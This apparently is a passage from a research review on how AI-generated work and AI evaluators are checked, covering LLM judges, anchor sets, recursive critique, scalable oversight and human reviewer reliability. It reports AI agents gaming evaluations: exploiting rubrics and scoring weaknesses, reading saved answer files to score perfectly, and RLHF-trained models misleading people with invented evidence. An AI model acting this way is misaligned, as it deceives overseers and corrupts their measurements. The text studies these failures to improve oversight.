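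Nobody checked how good the AI-written papers were, so it is unclear whether this made the reviewer fairer. The new score counts every collected paper as deserving rejection. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the human and AI-written papers are equally good. The AI agents worked from the titles and abstracts of human papers, so a fair reviewer might well have accepted fewer of the AI-written ones.

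The extra term let the search choose a reviewer that the anchor set alone would have ruled out. The new reviewer was right on 80 of the 100 human papers and the old one on 84, so the old one would have won on accuracy. Under the new score, the old reviewer gets 0.61 if it accepts all the collected papers again. At these held-out rates, the new reviewer scores higher if it rejects more than 22% of them.

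### A metric that starts from ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Its evaluator combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. A search adds, changes and removes detectors to make the combined metric agree with a reference set of ten items. The search also favours metrics that fit the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A held-out set, which the search never uses, serves as an audit. People can inspect the finished metric detector by detector, which is harder with a single LLM judge.

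This metric was tested in a second search, which used it to improve an agent's skills. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88% to 110% of the gain that the same search produced with ground truth or the best available rubric. For example, if ground truth had raised a success rate from 50% to 60%, the evolved metric would have raised it to between 58.8% and 61%.

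This result is remarkable because ten examples can't establish that a metric is accurate. If the labels are yes or no, a metric that guesses at random matches all ten about once in 1,000 tries, and a search can easily try 1,000 metrics. Even a metric chosen in advance could match all ten and still be wrong on about a quarter of other examples. The search therefore has to rely heavily on the consensus term and the audit to identify accurate metrics, and the consensus can be wrong wherever the outputs share an error.

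The metric still needed the labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed the guards that tied it to its anchor items, it became a detector that measured nothing useful, which did not happen when they removed the procedure for adding and retiring detectors. Ten labels seem to be enough to rule out a useless metric, which is a much lower standard than ensuring an accurate one.

The evidence is strongest for code and database queries, where a correct answer exists and the method is least needed. Reports were the one case without an answer key. There, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric. An independent judge detected this, and changing one detector fixed the problem. The final check relied on another judge, which knew the task and preferred the new reports to those from before the search in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

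*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a method that uses no human labels. One model writes criteria for each question, and a small frozen judge applies them to two answers. The criteria earn a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer already marked as better, and 0 otherwise. All the pairs come from the output of the model being trained, so the method depends entirely on the rule that marks one answer as better.

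### Judges that grade judges

Another approach leaves the evaluator unchanged and has a second LLM examine its verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work. The second LLM, called a *meta-judge*, sees the original task, the answer, and the first judge's score and reasons. It can discard the verdict, choose the best of several, or write a new one.

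Discarding doubtful verdicts can help if the meta-judge's errors differ from the judge's. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time, and the meta-judge keeps 80% of its right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. Then 79% of the remaining verdicts are right, but 29% of the candidates no longer have a verdict. If the meta-judge keeps wrong verdicts as often as right ones, the share of right verdicts stays at 70%.

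In one study in the survey, a group of meta-judges improved precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, and by 8% over a single meta-judge. The study used only 350 judgments. Another method, Meta-Rewarding, has a model answer questions, judge its own answers and then judge those judgments, and trains it on the results. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another LLM compares answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

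The gains slowed in later rounds. The meta-judge still favoured judgments in a particular position, and the judge gave high scores so often that it had trouble separating good answers from slightly better ones. Silva and colleagues consider the general approach promising but conclude that stacking several layers of LLM judges has limited value. The models share biases, and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a verdict is consistent with its reasons, so it can miss a wrong verdict supported by coherent reasons.

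### Does judging get easier at each level?

People could stay at the top of such a chain if each level were easier to judge than the one below. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) assume that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at every further level. A long proof is hard to review, for example, but a critique picks out the steps that matter, so a reader can concentrate on those.

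They tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a person saw two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the second level, a person also saw two of these critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5% with one level of critique, 90.6% with two and 93.8% with three. Accuracy also rose on the other four kinds of question, and people didn't need much more time at the higher levels.

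Some of this improvement comes from combining more people's work. A second-level critique takes about as much effort as five separate answers, so Wen and colleagues also tested a majority vote of five answers. On mathematics, the vote reached 81.8%, well short of the critiques' 90.6%. On questions from China's civil service exam, it reached 83.6%, one or two questions out of 64 below the critiques' 85.9%.

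They then had people judge AI answers to questions too hard for most of the participants. At the first two levels, people were usually more accurate than the AI output they were reading. Their accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four comparisons, for instance from 70.3% to 65.6% on mathematics with the larger model. Each comparison is small, but together they give little evidence that a third level helps.

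AI models mostly failed to benefit from critique. For Qwen2.5 14B, judging was no easier at higher levels. When it saw one right answer and one wrong one, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time at the first level, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third. When both answers were wrong, it almost never reached the right answer.

Chains of overseers can also fail when each one faces a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a process in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. For an ability gap of 400 Elo points (in chess, the stronger player would expect about 91% of the points), the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% to 13.5% in three others. It was lower still for stronger systems. The overseer played against an opponent in these games, so they are a harsher test than checking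 work from a model that is trying to be right.

The assumption is most plausible when a critic can point to one definite error. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. One model answers a question, and another, the critic, tries to find a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a faulty algebra step, that someone can check without understanding the whole answer. A panel of other models rules on the alleged error. If the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid objection.

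Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The model rankings stayed consistent when they resampled the data and when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, but without one, we know only that these critics found no error. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and say that the method suits fields where wrong answers have checkable errors. It would work for a paper with a false lemma, but not for one that is correct and unimportant, because that paper has no faulty step for a critic to find.

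### Giving fixed rules the final say

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from September 2026, draws on months of running searches that rewrote prompts for contract review and similar work. It recommends treating an LLM judge as an adviser. In its system, one model diagnoses failures and a second proposes edits to the prompt. Mechanical rules limit the number of edits and reject any that tell the agent to look for files or that break the output format. A third model then grades the remaining edits, but it can't overrule a rejection by the mechanical rules. The system tries each edit that the third model approves and reverses it if the pass rate on labelled cases falls.

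Over about fifty rounds, the fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of these lowered the pass rate after the LLM grader had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The grader had read the text of the edits but could not predict from it how the agent would behave.

However, the fixed checks rely on the labels, which can be wrong. In one project, a program turned human reviewers' records into labels. It marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever a particular phrase was missing from the record, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge counted the report as a false alarm because the label was wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the agent's agreement with the label but made it worse at the job.

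A test against the same labels can't catch the harmful edit, because the edit raises the pass rate. A held-out set would miss it too if the same program had produced its labels.

Another bad label helped expose cheating. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no agent would do if it read the contract honestly. Some agents still scored 100% on that set of 47 cases because they had found saved results containing the answers. Without access to those files, the agent scored 68.1%. The paper now recommends planting an impossible case in each test set, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

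### What an anchor set can and cannot select for

Each of these methods reduces the amount of checking that people have to do, but rests on something that the method itself doesn't check:

| Method | What decides | What it finally rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Score on an anchor set, sometimes with a penalty for accepting AI-written work | Conference decisions, human grades and test results |
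| Evolved set of detectors | Agreement with ten items and a consensus, followed by an audit | The labels in both sets, plus an independent judge for reports |
| Judges of judges | A second model's opinion of the verdict | That model's judgement |
| Recursive critique | Whoever reads the last critiques | The last reader's judgement, and the assumption that judging gets easier |
| Search for a definite error | A check of one alleged error | The checker's judgement and the critics' ability to find errors |
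| Fixed rules above an LLM judge | Mechanical rules and a pass rate | The list of rules and the labels |

Anchor sets prevent *drift*, in which an evaluator and the agents it scores move together towards work that the evaluator rates highly but isn't good. Agents can't influence the anchor labels, so an evaluator that becomes lenient or starts to reward an irrelevant habit scores lower on the anchor set, as long as the set contains examples that expose the change.

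The same mechanism limits what the evaluator can learn. If none of the anchor papers contains fabricated data, a reviewer that detects fabrication scores no higher than an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so under the tie rule it can't replace the other. If checking for fabrication makes it reject even one good anchor paper, it scores lower. Iacob and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest using the anchor set as a safeguard while other objectives improve the evaluator further. Their penalty for accepting AI-written papers is a first attempt at such an objective, but it replaces missing labels with an assumption about which papers are bad.

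An evaluator can also fit the anchor set too closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a code judge tuned on 15 directories matched the labels on 12 of them (80%), but on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). It matched about 16 of the other 39 (41%), but those 39 had model-made labels, which may explain some of the drop. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric had not improved agreement on the full set. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 23 directories to 28, only three more than with the original prompt.

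Statistics from inside the loop don't show what the anchor set leaves out. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses systems in which a verifier checks a cheap model's answers and sends those it rejects for more expensive processing. As the cheap model learns to avoid rejection, its remaining errors are increasingly the kinds the verifier misses. The rejection rate falls, and the accepted answers look nearly perfect because the verifier has missed any errors they contain.

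One remedy in that paper resembles the random checks that Li and colleagues propose, except that the errors also go back into training. A search could add such cases to its anchor set too. It would then have to re-test the current evaluator on the enlarged set, because the old score would no longer be comparable with a challenger's. Someone would also have to label the new cases correctly, including those the evaluator had already misjudged.

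## What human judgement adds, and how far it can be trusted

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building web applications with AI agents. One agent, the generator, wrote the application. Another, the evaluator, clicked through it in a browser as a user would and passed or failed each stage of the work. Both agents ran on the model Claude.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, picked out verdicts that differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. After several rounds of this, the engineer found the evaluator's grading reasonable. Even then, the applications had awkward layouts and bugs in features that the evaluator had not explored.

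In one test, the engineer asked for a tool for making retro video games. An agent working alone produced a tool whose games ignored the player's input. The full system, which also had a planning agent, produced a tool with playable games, at over 20 times the cost. The full system's result was clearly better, but the two runs differed in several ways. The account also doesn't include a count of how often the evaluator and the engineer agreed, before or after the rewriting.

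The engineer used a similar pair of agents to design web pages and wrote four criteria for the evaluator: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. Scored examples in the prompt brought the evaluator's judgement closer to the engineer's preferences. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, yet the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

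### Finding a fault and deciding that it matters

The engineer sometimes made the evaluation more accurate. A person who clicks a button, for example, may find a fault that the evaluator missed. In other cases, the engineer set the standard. When the evaluator identified faults but still approved the work, the engineer had to decide how serious a fault must be for the work to fail. The engineer also decided that originality counts for more than craft.

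A choice of standard can't be wrong in the way a factual verdict can, because there is no separate fact for it to match. If the engineer wants distinctive pages, someone who prefers plain ones hasn't found a mistake. The written criteria can still fail to express what their author wants, which may be why the engineer sometimes preferred a middle page. They can also have unintended effects, as when the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look. And a person who sets a standard for other people is partly predicting what they will want, and that prediction can be false.

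Judging research involves both checking whether an error is real and deciding whether it is substantive. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI system looked for errors in published AI papers, and experts confirmed that 263 of the 316 problems it flagged were real. The experts disagreed about which were substantive.

Experts may agree no more about facts than about importance, once chance agreement is taken into account. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated individual comments from human and AI reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. When two scientists rated the same comment, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. However, they considered most comments correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on correctness, compared with about 42% on significance, which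 had three levels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for the two, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance.

Spelling out the criteria seems to help graders agree. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, found higher agreement on explicit criteria, such as recognising a standard relationship, than on criteria that required interpretation. This was true for both human and AI graders.

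### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know their full standard until they have graded some work. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and chooses automatic checks that fit those grades. The practitioners graded outputs from a language model that had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

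Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

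Shankar and colleagues describe a circle much like Chisholm's, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that graders' criteria would stop changing with more time, and compare graders to courts, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. Their study had only nine participants, who spent at most 40 minutes each, so it can't show whether criteria eventually settle.

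The participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that their first rule was too strict, or because they lowered the standard to what the model could manage. In a search, the second would mean that the person's standard shifted with the candidates. Anchor sets guard against that shift, but an anchor set labelled under a rule that was too strict would hold the search to a standard the person no longer accepts.

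In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) looked for changes in judgement over time among 63 researchers at Duke University. The researchers rated two batches of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each batch had six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, but the researchers weren't told that one idea was repeated.

The researchers' overall ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect repetition. One person's rating would have to move by more than 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change significantly. This looks more like noise than drift, despite the paper's title.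 The study gave everyone a fixed list of eight qualities to rate, so it couldn't have detected people adding new criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the second batch of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score of the idea repeated in both rounds had risen by more than that. After correcting for this rise, they found no gain (a change of −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45). They recommend including repeated items whenever people rate work over several rounds. This takes little extra effort and helps show whether higher scores reflect better work or more generous raters.

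### Do people end the regress?

The evidence suggests that experts don't agree reliably with one another and can be fooled too easily, so their verdicts may not be a sound final check for a search.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, from 2014, which used about 170 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021. The committees disagreed about 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In 2021, random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

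Some of these disagreements were over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, and excluding them lowers the 2021 figure to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This is a problem when a search relies on people to pick the single best candidate.

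The disagreement doesn't show whether the committees mostly accept bad papers or mostly reject good ones. If every paper is either good or bad and the two committees make errors independently, very different committees could have produced the 2021 results. If 10% of the submissions were good, committees that each accepted 97% of the good papers and 15% of the bad ones would produce those results, and only 42% of the papers they accepted would be good. If 45% were good, committees that each accepted 50% of the good papers and 0.5% of the bad ones would produce the same results, and 99% of the papers they accepted would be good.

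Experts can also disagree with each other by more than the difference a study is meant to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small exploratory study, two experts scored analyses by AI agents with and without added instructions. The average scores for the two kinds of agent differed by 0.39 points, but the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average.

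*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work on automated science, reports that human peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. The best automated reviewer in *ProReviewer* found 27%, although the errors were of different kinds from those in the human trials.

People can also judge a model's answers less accurately as training makes the model better at getting their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with scores meant to imitate human ratings. In their experiments, people had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to check each program.

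The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong work more convincing. On the reading questions, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. With a more general reward model, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. So f rose sharply for human evaluators, just as it can for an LLM judge when a search selects for outputs the judge accepts. The models were small ones from 2023, and the evaluators were short of time.

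### Why a fallible standard can still help

Wen and colleagues could measure these errors, which people made in a hurry, only because other people had worked carefully without a time limit. Three to five of them had settled the correct answer to each reading question, and others had written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

More time and discussion don't always bring agreement. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed the same set of papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after responses and discussion. A second committee was more useful for finding specific problems. The conference planned to accept any duplicated paper that either committee wanted, but it rejected four of them because of a flaw it considered fatal. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and together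 worked out conditions for acceptance. Discussion may be better at bringing out a decisive fact than at getting reviewers to agree on a paper's merit.

People can also look at what happened afterwards, such as whether a result held up or whether anyone used a program. This corrects some errors in the original judgement, but often nobody checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. The other results weren't necessarily wrong, but readers had less to check them with than they might have assumed.

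A person can also answer for a decision by giving reasons for it and losing standing if it was careless. This doesn't show that the decision was right, but it is one of the "other grounds" on which people accept a final verdict. It makes little sense, though, to hold reviewers responsible for work they had no power to stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead after a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it.

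Human judgement doesn't have to be perfect to correct a less accurate evaluator. When a person and an automatic evaluator give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is right. Cases where both are right add equally to both accuracies, so the person is right in most disagreements exactly when the person is more accurate overall, however much their errors overlap. If the person is right 80% of the time and the evaluator 75%, with independent errors, the person is right in 57% of the disagreements, so deferring to the person helps only a little.

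Telling whether people are more accurate than LLM judges requires a fair comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined evidence that LLM judges had outperformed people. Such results can come from comparing a judge with the pooled verdict of several people, but comparing people only with each other. If everyone is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, two people agree 68% of the time, while a judge of the same accuracy agrees with the majority of three people 74% of the time. The judge looks better only because the majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. When people and judges were compared against the same kind of target, people did better overall on all three benchmarks in the study.

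A person judging matters of fact is another evaluator with a t and an f, often a good one, so the regress continues. The regress stops with people only when they choose the standard, because there is no further fact for their choice to match. It is still worth checking that the written criteria express what those people want, and that those people have the right to decide for everyone the work affects.

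### Research that comes with a score

Some research problems have a numerical outcome, so nobody has to judge each attempt. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report an experiment on such a problem, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The task was to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

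(trained model's performance − weak model's performance) / (best achievable performance − weak model's performance).

The best achievable performance is what the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the best achievable performance were 80%, a score of 0.5 would mean that the trained model was right 70% of the time.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in another five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

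According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in two areas where the agents had not developed it, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. A test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary says the production-scale test used the agents' most effective method. The technical report describes it as one of the top methods and gives it a score of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. The researchers tried only one method in production, and they suspect the way they applied it was at fault.

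Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. Their experiment supports this for problems that already have a good score. The agents were extremely good at raising the score, but it was unclear whether the score measured something that would generalize. However, the researchers picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, so the experiment provides little evidence about research where no such score exists.

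*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. None of these has a single true score, so the agents worked to improve three to five public benchmarks for each. The total score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A hidden benchmark and open-ended conversations with an AI auditor tested whether the improvements extended beyond the public benchmarks.

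The top method for each of the ten behaviours improved the hidden benchmark. Improvements on just one benchmark did not generalise, which is a good reason to use several imperfect measures. The agents' best methods also outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. That comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

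People therefore contributed mainly by deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues looked through about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it. This check would reveal common problems, but even if all 25 examples were sound, up to 11% of the benchmark could still be faulty (at 95% confidence).

They also had to decide how much harm to other abilities was acceptable. Scores on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed the check on general abilities because each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues say that this check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

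### Judging the work or the process behind it

In an essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a physics textbook, for example, a reader can check its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation does some of both, and evidence about the process matters more as the output gets harder to check.

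The engineer at Anthropic needed both kinds of evidence. The evaluator's final verdict was only a pass. The engineer read its logs, saw that it had found a fault and then dismissed it, and so learned what to change in the prompt.

Carlsmith also divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first kind tries to improve a number. The second, ordinary science, has experiments and predictions that can count against an idea, though people still have to interpret the results. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, which relies mostly on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, but much less so about the third, where experts still disagree. Experts disagree about existing safety research too, so an aim like "as good as the top human experts" leaves open which experts should judge.

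Studying the process could fill part of this gap, for example by testing how an AI system behaves on problems with known answers. But applying those results to conceptual research assumes that the system behaves similarly there. Using an anchor set to judge late candidates relies on the same assumption. People usually have independent reasons to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

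### Where human attention does most good

A search can produce far more candidates than people can read, so someone has to choose which ones to show them. The best choice depends on whether the aim is to measure the evaluator, find its mistakes or change what it rewards.

To measure an evaluator's quality, people need to check random samples of both the candidates it accepted and those it rejected. The accepted ones show how much bad work gets through, and the rejected ones show how much good work the search loses, though that takes many more labels. The samples should be random because an evaluator's errors may be concentrated where nobody would think to look. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines LLM verdicts with random human audits. The method's statistical guarantees held even when all the LLM judges were biased,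 and when they all failed together on about 8% of the items. The guarantees depend on the random audits, and better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed.

This guarantee assumes the human label is correct, so the auditor's mistakes become errors in the audit. Auditors can still check more of the cases that worry them if they record each case's chance of selection and correct for it. In Jarmak's example, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

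A person can find mistakes faster by reading cases where evaluators disagree than by reading a random sample. Suppose two evaluators are each wrong about 10% of candidates, and both are wrong about the same 4%. They disagree about 12% of candidates, and one of them is wrong every time. Reading 100 of these disagreements therefore turns up 100 errors, while only about 16 of 100 randomly chosen candidates would involve an error by either evaluator. But the disagreements include none of the 4% that both evaluators get wrong, so reading them can't replace the random sample.

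*When Models Disagree* (2026) applies this idea to public comments on government proposals. Four models label each comment, see one another's labels, and can revise their own. People then read the comments on which the models still disagree. Some of these comments will be ambiguous, and a person's verdict on them sets a standard as well as correcting a mistake. Writing down the reason for such a verdict is useful because the reason can become a new criterion.

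Writing criteria affects more verdicts than any other use of a person's time, because an evaluator applies each criterion to every candidate. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that a rubric's content affected how strict an LLM judge was more than any other influence it compared, including the choice of model. It also found that when a model revises a rubric used to grade its own model family, the rubric can take on that family's standard, even if nobody is optimising for a high score. This is a good reason for people to approve changes to the criteria, even when a model drafts them.

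Shankar and colleagues compared checks built from criteria that people had chosen with checks from a fully automatic method. For a system that wrote product descriptions, the human-chosen set used four checks and caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic set used nine and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. For a medical system, however, both sets caught 33% of the bad outputs, although the human-chosen set was smaller.

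Written criteria rarely state the whole standard. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher who had not worked with the communities applied rubrics based on those communities' views. Agreement with the rubrics' creator varied widely and was particularly low for images of guide canes, partly because the researcher lacked context that the creator took for granted. Scored examples, like those the engineer at Anthropic gave the evaluator, can convey some of what the written criteria leave out.

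Reading some candidates before writing the criteria also helps. One EvalGen participant, who regretted choosing criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. Participants also pointed out that some criteria, such as a word limit, are hard for people to check but easy for a program, so human grades on them are of little use.
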